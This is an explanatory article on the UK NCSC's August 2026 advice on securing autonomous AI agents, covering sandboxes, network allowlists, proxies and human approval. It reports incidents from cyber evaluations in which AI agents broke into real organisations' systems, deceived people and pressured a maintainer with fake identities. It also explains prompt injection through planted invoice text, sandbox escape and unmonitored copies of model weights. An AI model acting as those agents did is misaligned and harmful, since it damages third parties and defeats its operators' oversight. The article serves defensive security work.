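# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's August 2026 advice on autonomous AI agents

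## AI agents and the agency that issued the advice

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of government that advises on computer security, published interim advice for organisations that let AI agents act with little or no human approval. An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. Systems built from one or more agents are called "agentic AI". That summer, two AI companies and a UK government research body had disclosed that agents in their tests had, without anyone's approval, broken into real organisations' systems or tried to trick real people. The NCSC's advice covers how much freedom an agent should have, what it can access, who monitors it and how to stop it.

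### How an agent works

At the centre of most agents is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so an ordinary surrounding program does those things. This program gives the model a block of text, called the context, containing the goal, the operator's instructions, a description of each available tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model's reply specifies a tool and how to use it, such as which command to run or which web page to fetch. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, the budget runs out or somebody stops it.

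The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote joint guidance on agentic AI with the NCSC and four other agencies. One sample goal in the guidance is "minimise downtime for this server". On its first pass, an agent with that goal might ask for the server's logs. If the logs show that the server restarts whenever a security update installs, that fact is added to the context, and on the next pass the model may choose the command that turns updates off. This reduces downtime but leaves the server vulnerable to attack. The agencies give almost exactly this case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent does what its goal literally says but defeats the goal's purpose.

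Some systems give the agent a memory for storing notes, and some agents can start other agents (sub-agents) to handle parts of a job, but neither feature changes the underlying loop.

### What changes for security

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent acts on its own output. To do so it needs credentials, which are anything that proves the right to use a system, such as a password, a logged-in session, or an API key (the password one program presents to another). An agent therefore makes its mistakes with real authority to use those systems. Harmful actions are also harder to detect because, as the Australian agency and its partners point out, actions taken under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate.

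Agents also work faster than people can check them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attack contained more than 17,000 recorded events. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face used other AI models to reconstruct the attack in hours, which it said would usually take days. The case was extreme because the attacker spread its work over many short-lived computing environments. A single agent sorting invoices will produce far fewer events, but it can still finish a task before its supervisor has read the first page of the log.

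The hardest difference to manage between agents and conventional software is that nobody specifies an agent's steps beforehand. A programmer specifies each operation in conventional software, so a security team can read the code and work out which permissions it needs. An agent generates its steps only as the loop runs, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, wrote that "AI agents explore routes their operators did not intend" in its *Incident Report* (2026) on what went wrong in one of its own tests. Outsiders can also influence an agent's steps. Tool results enter the same context as the operator's instructions, so an attacker can plant text in a web page or email in the hope that the agent will treat it as an order (prompt injection).

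In a May 2026 post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC said that familiar concerns, including access control, supply chains, monitoring and incident response, still apply to agents. For this reason, most of the vocabulary in its August advice is older than AI agents. The May post also argued that autonomy and complexity make agents' behaviour harder to predict, test and govern.

### The vocabulary of containment

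If nobody can list an agent's steps in advance, the next best option is to limit what any step could do. For example, a company might want an agent to fix faults in its website.

The company would start with a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach. Often this is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The company puts a copy of the website's code in the sandbox and leaves out the customer database. The agent still needs some outside connections, perhaps to the store where the company keeps its code, so the company writes an allowlist of permitted connections and blocks all others. Blocking only known bad destinations works poorly against a program that tries many routes, because the company would have to list every bad destination.

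The company can route connections that need closer control through a proxy, a server between the agent and outside services that can inspect, block or alter the agent's requests. The proxy can hold an unusual request until a person approves it. It can also add a password to a request after the agent sends it, so the agent can use the password without seeing it.

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. The website agent might have permission to propose changes but not to publish them, and that permission might expire after an hour. The joint guidance describes a calendar bot that violates this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

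An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or expose if it malfunctioned or if somebody took it over. For the website agent, that is a copy of some code and a queue of proposed changes. If the same agent had an administrator's password, its blast radius would include everything the administrator can access, whether or not the agent needs it. The NCSC therefore counts the credentials available to an agent as part of its blast radius, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

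The word "sandbox" can mislead unless the reader also knows what access the sandbox allowed, which may be very broad by design. The AI Security Institute ran its agents inside virtual machines and deliberately gave them open internet access. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, allowed its test agents one narrow channel, a proxy for installing software packages, but the proxy turned out to have a flaw.

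### Cyber evaluations, and why testers remove the filters

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the AI Security Institute all happened during cyber evaluations, which test how well an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses. Developers run these tests before releasing a model because they need to know what it can do before they can choose suitable safeguards.

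One common test format is capture the flag, which human security specialists also use for training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Success is easy to score because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. But the testers do not prescribe a method, so any limits on what the model does to get the flag have to come from the sandbox or from explicit instructions about what is out of bounds.

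Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time. To see whether a model can combine them, testers build simulated networks called cyber ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so a single test can involve a very long series of choices.

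Testers also repeat these exercises many times. Fortune (2026) defines an evaluation run as a single test session in which a model is given a task in a controlled environment and its actions are logged. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs, counting only those in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. With that many runs, even very rare behaviour has a fair chance of appearing.

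Models on general release usually come with classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Testers often switch these off for cyber evaluations, because if a model fails to break into a machine while the classifier is running, they cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the filter blocked the attempt. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it runs its evaluation without the classifiers to estimate a model's maximal capabilities, and the AI Security Institute gives much the same explanation. Switching off a classifier does not necessarily remove the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's models kept their safety training in the tests that went wrong, while OpenAI's ran with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber tasks.

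The argument for removing the filters is sound but incomplete, because removing them leaves a model that has been instructed to attack something with one fewer layer between it and the outside world. Anthropic accepted that the practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." In a follow-up at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company added that cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce this kind of trouble because they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles.

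The incidents are good evidence of what capable agents may do when containment is the main restraint on them, but they give an ordinary business little evidence of how often an office agent will misbehave. The AI Security Institute stressed that nobody can buy the models in the configuration it tested, and that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. That is a company's judgement of its own product, and the NCSC has advised organisations not to rely solely on built-in safeguards, which can be bypassed.

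### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The government set it up in 2016 by merging several bodies, including GCHQ's own information security arm and the national computer emergency response team. NCSC staff write guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and help organisations recover from successful attacks. The centre's formal title is national technical authority for cyber security, but it has less power to give orders than the title suggests.

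The NCSC is an authority in the sense of an expert, not a regulator. Under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which govern operators of essential services, sector regulators alone take the regulatory decisions and the NCSC gives them technical advice, according to the UK Government's *NIS Guidance for Competent Authorities*. The NCSC also has no regulatory function under UK data protection law, which is the responsibility of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO describes the NCSC as a technical authority whose work has a clear link with the ICO's own enforcement. A company therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring the August advice. After a breach, however, a regulator might ask why the company had not taken a precaution that the NCSC had publicly recommended.

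*Cyber roundup* (2026), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes the advice as written for people who design and operate systems in public bodies and in businesses of every size, and who are responsible for the environments in which agents run.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading AI models before and after their release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its researchers get early access to models through agreements with the companies that make them, and report their findings to policymakers. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute tracks what the models can do and works with organisations such as the NCSC, which publish advice to businesses.

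AISI and the NCSC are close. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, and a minister told the UK Parliament that AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise. This makes the background to the August advice slightly odd, since one of the incidents that preceded it took place in AISI's own research environment.

### From the joint guidance to the August advice

The dates below are publication dates, and some of the events happened much earlier. The oldest known case at Anthropic dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after making its first disclosure.

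- 1 May 2026: The NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published their joint guidance, which appears in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026).
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its network. It did not yet know which model had powered the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, in the course of a cyber evaluation.
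- 30 July: Anthropic, which had begun checking its records because of OpenAI's announcement, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.
- 4 August: AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had taken action against real people and organisations. The NCSC issued a statement the same day in which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the recent incidents "a serious reminder" of the risks, as the UK Defence Journal reported.
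- 20 August: The NCSC published its advice on autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance, still in preparation, will eventually replace it.

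## What the NCSC advised on autonomy and human oversight

The NCSC published its August advice as a blog post, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. CIR Magazine reported in *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* that NCSC staff had been researching agents for some time and were already working with partners on formal guidance. They issued interim advice first because of several recent incidents of what the NCSC called "unsanctioned or unintended activity" by AI systems, a phrase the technology consultant Carl Heaton (2026) quotes in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*.

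The NCSC does not seem to have named any of the incidents. Neither Heaton nor Turner, who gives the fullest account, mentions a particular case. CIR Magazine connects the advice with AISI's test, but the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were also only a few weeks old, and the advice could refer to any of the three.

According to Turner, the NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that build the environments in which highly autonomous agents run, rather than for small firms that buy a ready-made assistant. Heaton, who advises such small firms, thinks they can still use the advice by asking the supplier whose identity the agent acts under, what the supplier logs, and how the customer can switch the agent off. The advice has no legal force, but the law firm Walker Morris put the NCSC's post first among its August stories for technology clients.

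### The statement of 4 August and the promised formal guidance

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also spoke in general terms in his statement on 4 August. The UK Defence Journal noted that the agency discussed no individual cases, while UKTN's *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models* (2026) presented the statement as a response to the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Whitehouse spoke of unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, with plans for responding to the unexpected. He also warned that organisations could not rely only on detecting incidents after they happened.

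That warning explains much of what the NCSC advised sixteen days later. An alert the next morning cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent to a stranger, or code it has submitted to someone else's project. In the August advice, most decisions about autonomy and oversight therefore come before the agent starts work.

The latest official statement on the formal guidance is *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), in which Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, told Parliament on 7 September that the NCSC was still developing it. He added that ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous systems through NCSC technical guidance, a forthcoming statutory code of practice or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge the security of essential services. Organisations could therefore face more pressure to adopt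 some of the August measures.

In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving agents. The government also planned to look at how organisations could report near misses. But the formal guidance had apparently not appeared by early December, so a blog post was still the NCSC's most specific advice on highly autonomous agents.

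In the same statement, Narayan said that existing best practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. He did not explain which measures would have prevented each incident, so his claim still needs checking against each case.

### How much autonomy, and how much risk

The NCSC wants organisations to begin by deciding how much autonomy a task needs. For example, an agent handling a firm's supplier invoices could recommend whether to pay each one and leave a clerk to make the payment. It could instead prepare the payment for the clerk to approve, or pay without approval.

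Most of the labour is in reading the invoice and matching it to an order, which the agent does in all three designs. Letting it also pay on its own saves the clerk perhaps a few more seconds per invoice, but allows a program to send the firm's money to anyone. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of invoices and the sums involved, but the firm should at least make the comparison. In May the NCSC had named "repetitive, well-understood and low risk" tasks as the most likely to benefit from agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Paying invoices is repetitive and well understood, but it is not low risk.

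The ICO points out that people also find it harder to specify fully what they want as agents gain autonomy and work in less predictable surroundings. Their instructions therefore become less reliable at the same time as mistakes become more serious.

Heaton argues that an agent can be unsafe even if it can only read. If it can see private information, read outside material and make outbound connections, an attacker can plant instructions on a web page telling it to put the private information into the next web address it visits. Whoever runs that address then has the information, even though the agent has changed no files. A firm therefore needs to consider what an agent could disclose as well as what it could alter.

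The NCSC wants organisations to decide next how much risk to accept, before they choose their controls. This order is sensible because a firm that has already installed an agent and trained its staff to use it has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. Infosecurity Magazine adds that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to their tolerance for risk. For example, an agent that began by sorting invoices may have gradually gained access to the payment system as staff granted it more permissions for convenience.

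The NCSC leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. This is a weakness because the organisation that runs an agent may not be the one that suffers the damage. In the summer's incidents, the agents broke into other organisations' systems and approached strangers. Narayan told Parliament that the organisations affected in each incident had met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions, so ordinary compliance had not protected them. An operator will accept too much risk unless it counts the likely losses of people who never agreed to take part as well as its own.

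### Why the model's own safeguards are not enough

The NCSC treats a model's built-in refusals and filters as only a baseline, because people can bypass them and they may be too weak for higher-risk settings.

Even if nobody attacks the safeguards, they also cannot cover rules specific to one firm, such as a rule that nobody pays a new supplier until the finance director has telephoned that supplier. A developer designs the safeguards for all its customers, so they target actions that are harmful almost anywhere, such as writing malicious software. A general-purpose filter cannot easily tell a payment that breaks the firm's rule from any other payment.

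The NCSC suggests extra safeguards where the consequences of failure exceed what an organisation will tolerate. Turner lists classifiers, "deterministic provers" and wider technical controls. A classifier estimates whether an action is dangerous, so it can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but it will sometimes be wrong. A deterministic prover uses fixed logical rules to check whether an action satisfies a stated condition, and gives the same answer every time. It could confirm that a payment goes to an approved account and is below a set limit, but it could not tell whether the invoice was fraudulent, because nobody can fully define fraud as a condition for it to check. The two methods fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both when the stakes are high.

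### Threat modelling and red lines

Before switching an agent on, the organisation should carry out threat modelling, which means listing how the system could fail or be misused and what would follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC advises examining the agent's prompts, tools and networks, and the services it can reach. The organisation should then use the results to decide which further controls it needs.

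Turner's description includes services that the agent can reach indirectly, which are easy to miss. The invoice agent needs a mailbox because suppliers send invoices by email, and a list of its official permissions would show only "email". But many online services also send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox and follow links could take over accounts that nobody intended to give it, perhaps including the firm's bank account.

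The organisation should also write down which activities are inside and outside the agent's scope, including any "red lines" the agent must never cross. For the invoice agent, one red line might be changing a supplier's bank details. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends limiting AI assistants' permitted work to specific tasks. For example, it says that summarising approved documents carries less risk than having access to everything.

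A good red line names an action that a computer can recognise. A firm can enforce "Never change bank details" by removing the agent's permission to edit that field, but "Never harm a supplier relationship" depends on the model's judgement, however firmly the rule is worded. Writing the red lines down early helps the firm see which ones it can enforce.

### Instructions, and how agents lose them

The NCSC advises organisations to tell an agent what it should achieve, which actions it may take and when it should stop and seek human approval. "Remember that an AI agent is not human," the agency wrote, warning that agents lack common sense and may interpret goals literally. This warning is compatible with Whitehouse's remark about human-like deception, because an agent can produce a message that would count as a lie if a person wrote it and still lack the common sense that would lead most employees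 to check with their manager first.

People often don't tell an agent when to stop, because a human colleague would not need to be told. A clerk who cannot match an invoice to an order will ask somebody, but an agent told only to clear the queue may match the invoice to the wrong order, because an empty queue is its only defined end point. A similar problem arose in the summer's tests, where, according to Narayan, operators sometimes set tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and sometimes told the models they were in a simulation when the models could reach the real internet. Clearer wording would not fix the second problem, because the information itself was false.

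Even a good instruction can be lost during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a task grows too long, the surrounding program typically replaces the older part with a summary. Suppose the firm's first instruction to the invoice agent is to ask before paying more than £5,000. After several hours, the program summarises the work so far as 140 invoices paid and 60 remaining. The summary is accurate but omits the limit. If the next invoice is for £9,000, nothing in the context indicates that the agent should ask before paying it.

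The NCSC advises considering what compression might remove and repeating critical instructions where necessary. The most dependable way to repeat them is for the surrounding program to insert them each time it calls the model, so that they remain even if the summary omits them.

Repeating the instruction keeps it in the model's context but cannot guarantee that the model will follow it, because the model's output is probabilistic and an invoice may contain planted text that contradicts the firm's instructions. The NCSC's advice is "do not rely on prompting alone". It recommends combining prompts with technical and operational controls so that a second measure still works when the first fails, which is called defence in depth. The firm could set its payment system to refuse any payment above £5,000 without the clerk's authorisation. This limit works whether the agent has lost the instruction,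 misread it or followed somebody else's. The prompt is still useful because with it the agent will waste less time on payments that the system would refuse.

### In, on and out of the loop

The NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement, and the right one depends on what could happen if the agent acted unexpectedly.

With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before the agent takes it. The Isle of Man centre recommends this for high-impact actions, such as sending external emails or deleting data.

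With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The ICO describes agents whose users can watch them navigate a browser in real time. A user can stop an agent that is filling in the wrong form, but only if they notice before the agent submits it.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the agent's actions. The tests behind the summer's incidents came close to this. Narayan said operators gave the agents a task and left them to complete it over hours or days with little or no further human involvement.

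These definitions follow Turner. In Heaton's version, the first level is an agent that only makes suggestions, and approval of each step moves to the second. This makes "on the loop" much stricter for Heaton than for Turner. A buyer whose supplier promises a human on the loop should ask whether the agent waits for that person's approval before each step.

A single agent can also work at several levels. The firm might let its invoice agent read and match invoices without review, have a clerk watch as it files them, and require approval for payments. The clerk can then focus on the steps where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

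For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends keeping human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, with real-time monitoring and named individuals or groups responsible for what the agents do. Naming who is responsible prevents the common situation in which finance and IT each assume the other is watching the agent. Those named still need time to watch it and the authority to stop it, even when a senior manager wants to keep it. The NCSC had partly addressed this in its May post, which New Business reproduced, by recommending that organisations empower responsible people to intervene and give them reasons to do so.

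The NCSC also suggests that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours, when more people are available to supervise, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is a modest but valuable suggestion, because an agent that has a human on the loop during the day loses that oversight when staff go home, even if no setting has changed, unless the firm pays someone to supervise it overnight. A firm should therefore treat overnight running as a new decision about autonomy and ask which of its controls would still work with no staff present.

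### How well human approval works

Human control is less reliable when people are asked for approval all day, because they tend to give it. Many people in the industry still see it as the main answer to the risks of agents. Scott Walker, chief architect at the security company Orange Cyberdefense, told CIR Magazine that the best approach means "putting people in control while using AI to support decision-making".

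Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

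Anthropic's 93% approval rate does not show that people approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse those 10 and another 60 that are merely unhelpful, and so approve 93%. A careless reviewer who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about nine of the 10 harmful requests. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing how often each approves requests that should be refused, which Anthropic's figure does not measure.

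The move towards automatic approval is stronger evidence, because users who have turned off approval prompts cannot be reading them. But Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work done between one user message and the next.) Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for problems, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in the NCSC's terms.

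That may be reasonable for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but it would be much less so for the clerk, who cannot undo a payment. The figures also compare different groups of users of one company's product, and people who keep using an agent may have already trusted it more. Still, a firm whose safety case depends on approval should prevent its staff from switching it off.

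Human review worked in the most serious case in the AI Security Institute's test. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reported that the maintainer refused. In its summary of the incident, ICAEW said human vigilance was more crucial than technical barriers against more capable agents, and recommended training staff with scenarios from their own roles.

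However, one refusal cannot establish a success rate, and the maintainer was in a better position than most approvers because they knew the code, were examining one specific change and had no stake in the agent finishing its task. The maintainer was also a stranger to AISI, and an operator cannot count the alertness of people it might harm as one of its own controls.

The NCSC recommends human oversight together with technical limits, rather than approval alone, and those limits can reduce the number of questions people have to answer. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. If the sandbox makes an action harmless, nobody needs to approve it. The invoice agent could, without asking, pay small amounts to known suppliers whose account details have not changed. That might leave the clerk with ten decisions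 a day instead of two hundred. The clerk should make those decisions from the original invoice and the firm's own records rather than the agent's summary, since any text planted in the invoice could have influenced the summary too.

I find this reply convincing for firms that reduce the number of requests, but much less so for firms that leave a clerk clicking through two hundred. Handing the approvals to another AI model would only partly solve the problem. Anthropic built a classifier to make some of these decisions for Claude Code's users, and it missed 17% of the overreaching actions in a small set of real examples. A firm can test its own reviewers in much the same way by slipping in a few requests they should refuse, such as a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, and counting how many they approve.

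## What the NCSC advised on limiting, watching and stopping agents

After an organisation has decided how much autonomy an agent needs and who approves what, it still has to set up the environment the agent runs in. The NCSC's technical measures cover what the agent can connect to, which credentials it can use, what records it leaves and how somebody can stop it.

The invoice agent, an invented example with invented figures, can illustrate what each measure does. A firm receives 200 supplier invoices a day by email. The agent reads each one, matches it to an order in the accounting system and prepares a payment, which a clerk releases at the bank. The finance manager set the agent up on her own computer, under her own login, so it can reach everything she can.

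An invoice might arrive with small print addressed to any AI system that reads it, giving a new bank account for the supplier and asking for the firm's supplier list to be sent to an outside address. The model may well ignore these instructions, but the firm cannot count on it. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the Australian Signals Directorate considers this kind of attack, called prompt injection, unfixable and urges organisations to put controls around the model instead.

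### The sandbox and its boundary

According to Turner, the NCSC advises that agents should always run in a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine mentions robust sandboxes only for higher-risk deployments. The two accounts are compatible if every agent needs a sandbox and agents that could do more damage need a stronger one.

Heaton describes five parts of that boundary: where the code runs, the agent's network connections, what it can do on the machine, its identities and credentials, and the data it can access. A firm can secure four of these and leave the fifth exposed. If the finance manager moves the agent into a well-sealed virtual machine but leaves it logged in to the bank, her files are safer but the firm's money is still at risk.

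If the firm copies only the day's invoices and the open orders into the virtual machine, the agent can no longer leak the payroll file. But it also can't check an odd invoice against last year's contract unless somebody adds the contract. In *Sandboxing and AI* (2026), security engineer Ashley Kingscote describes this as a delicate balance, because the agent has to perform many privileged actions while its owner restricts its permissions. The title of Townsend's *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (2026) suggests that security chiefs face the same trade-off.

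Sandboxes can also accumulate sensitive data. After 20 working days, the virtual machine could hold 4,000 invoices, many with bank details. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's life cycle so that code, intellectual property and secrets do not build up there. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA to organisations that train or test highly capable agents, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If the firm destroys the virtual machine every evening and builds a new one, an intruder would find at most one day's invoices.

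The agent then loses its notes as well, such as a note that one supplier always puts the order number in the file name. The firm could save the notes elsewhere, but somebody should read them first, because any planted text in them would otherwise return every morning.

### Four levels of network access

The NCSC advises denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the connections that the task requires. Every list has omissions, but a firm will notice when it forgets to permit a connection, because a task fails and somebody complains. If it permitted everything by default, a connection it forgot to block would go unnoticed until an agent or an attacker used it.

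Heaton sets out the NCSC's four levels of network restriction:

- **Level 1:** the agent has unrestricted internet access.
- **Level 2:** the agent can reach only an approved list of destinations.
- **Level 3:** the agent can reach only the service that runs its AI model.
- **Level 4:** the agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The payments agent on the finance manager's computer is at level 1. If the model follows the planted instruction, it can send the supplier list to any address.

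At level 2 the firm would allow the mail server, the accounting system, the bank and the model service. Heaton regards this as the level that stops an agent leaking private data through the web addresses it visits. He is right, but data can also leak through an approved destination. The mail server has to be on the list because invoices arrive there, and if the agent is allowed to send email as well as read it, it can send the supplier list to a stranger. Large file-storage services pose a similar problem, because one allowlist entry may cover the accounts of millions of customers, including the attacker's.

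Level 2 also takes upkeep, because some suppliers email a link to an invoice instead of the invoice itself, and each supplier's website needs its own allowlist entry. Whoever maintains the list may be tempted to approve whole categories of site, which slowly returns the agent to level 1. The allowlist should also cover the office network, since an agent that cannot reach the internet may still be able to reach the payroll computer.

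At level 3 the agent has no connection to the mail server, so it cannot email anyone. A program with no AI in it collects the invoices, puts them in the sandbox and later picks up the prepared payments. The contents of the invoices still go to the company that runs the model. The firm should check whether that company's service can search the web for the model, because that would give the agent an indirect route to the internet.

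Level 4 also removes the outside model company. It resembles the arrangement the NCSC considers most robust for particularly high-risk activities, which Turner describes as an isolated, disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded beforehand. The firm would have to buy hardware that can run a model, choose a model that its developer lets customers download, and bring in each update by hand. This is probably excessive for 200 invoices a day.

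Some work is also much less useful without internet access. AISI gave its test agents access because real attackers would have it, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has since tightened that access.

Even at level 4, the planted line reaches the model because it is in an invoice that the agent has to read. The agent may still prepare a payment to the wrong account, and the clerk may release it. Network limits restrict what can get out, but do little about false information that the firm brings in. NVIDIA says that its sandboxing advice does not address inaccurate or manipulated output, which it leaves to users.

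### Requests that the list does not cover

An allowlist permits or blocks a given connection consistently, so it suits connections that the firm can predict. When an agent needs less predictable internet access, the NCSC suggests a proxy that can interpret the protocol or service in use and require manual approval for communications outside the agreed boundaries.

A simple filter detects only which website the agent is trying to contact, while a service-aware proxy can also detect whether the agent is downloading an invoice or uploading a file, and to whose account. When a new supplier sends a download link, the proxy holds the agent's request and shows the clerk the address and any data the agent is trying to send. The clerk can allow the download and refuse an upload to the same site.

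NVIDIA adds that a person should approve every instance of an action that would otherwise break the isolation rules, and that approving once and then allowing repeats is inadequate. This is stricter than most people would like, but it makes sense because a repeated action can have a different effect. The agent's first request to a website might fetch an invoice, while its second might leak the supplier list by including it in the web address.

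Holding requests causes delay, and if the proxy held too many, people would again approve them without reading them. The firm should therefore add routine destinations to the allowlist, so that the proxy holds only unusual requests. The clerk can read five held requests a day, but 100 a day would probably mean that the allowlist is wrong.

The clerk also needs to know that fetching a page is not always harmless. Heaton points out that a simple request can trigger a confirmation or a password reset. A proxy can show the clerk the address, but often not what the other company's computer will do when it receives the request.

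### Separating the agent, its supporting services and the model

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC advises separating agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference services (which run the trained model) where possible. For the payments agent, the virtual machine that executes its commands would be in one place, the proxy and log store in another, and the model in a third.

If all of these ran on one computer, an agent that took control of it could alter its own logs, change its allowlist and read the credentials in the proxy. If they run separately, an agent that controls its virtual machine can use the other services only in the ways they allow. For example, the log store might accept new entries and reject every other request.

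A model that an organisation hosts itself needs particular care. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. An agent with its own unmonitored copy could keep running after its operators cut off the original. The payments firm rents its model from an outside company, so it has no weights for the agent to copy, but it should still make sure the agent cannot open a second account with a model service.

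Separation gives the firm more machines to maintain and more connections that can break. If the proxy fails on the last day of the month, the suppliers wait for their money. Attackers could also still use the connections between the parts, so each service should accept as few kinds of request as it can.

### How far to isolate the computer

The NCSC's second four-level scale covers compute isolation, or how far an agent is kept from sharing a processor, memory and operating system with other programs. Turner describes only the lowest and highest levels. At the lowest, the agent runs alongside other programs without isolation, and at the highest it has dedicated hardware.

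Two common arrangements, containers and virtual machines, fall between them, although the NCSC may divide the middle differently. A container gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory and devices. Containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the shared kernel can expose everything else on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for this reason, noting that coding agents in particular run arbitrary code by design.

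An agent on dedicated hardware doesn't share its computer with other workloads. This helps most when the agent runs unpredictable code and would otherwise run alongside valuable systems, as when a company tests an agent's hacking skills in the same data centre as its customer records. The organisation pays for a computer that may sit idle at night and takes longer to replace than a virtual machine.

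A high level on this scale does not make up for a low level on the network scale. An agent on its own server with unrestricted internet access can still attack strangers' systems. The payments agent mostly reads documents and makes requests to the accounting system. A virtual machine is a sensible choice for it, but dedicated hardware would add little protection, because the main danger is what the agent may do in the accounting system and at the bank.

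### Planning for the sandbox to fail

The NCSC warns that agents could escape a sandbox by finding and exploiting weaknesses in the controls around them. It encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and to validate their configurations regularly. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA gave a stronger warning, advising organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After the summer's incidents, this is a reasonable assumption for very capable agents in cyber tests. It is pessimistic for an office agent that sorts invoices, but the precautions are much the same.

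Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If two layers each have a one in 100 chance of failing during a year, and the failures are independent, both fail in about one year in 10,000. But if one administrator's password controls both, the second layer adds almost no protection against someone who gets that password. Before buying another layer, the firm should check what its existing layers have in common.

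A staff member could test the payments sandbox by logging in to the virtual machine, trying to reach a forbidden website and a colleague's computer, and confirming that both attempts fail. This takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after every change to the network. The test covers only the routes somebody thought to try. The US agencies therefore recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. They recommend using AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

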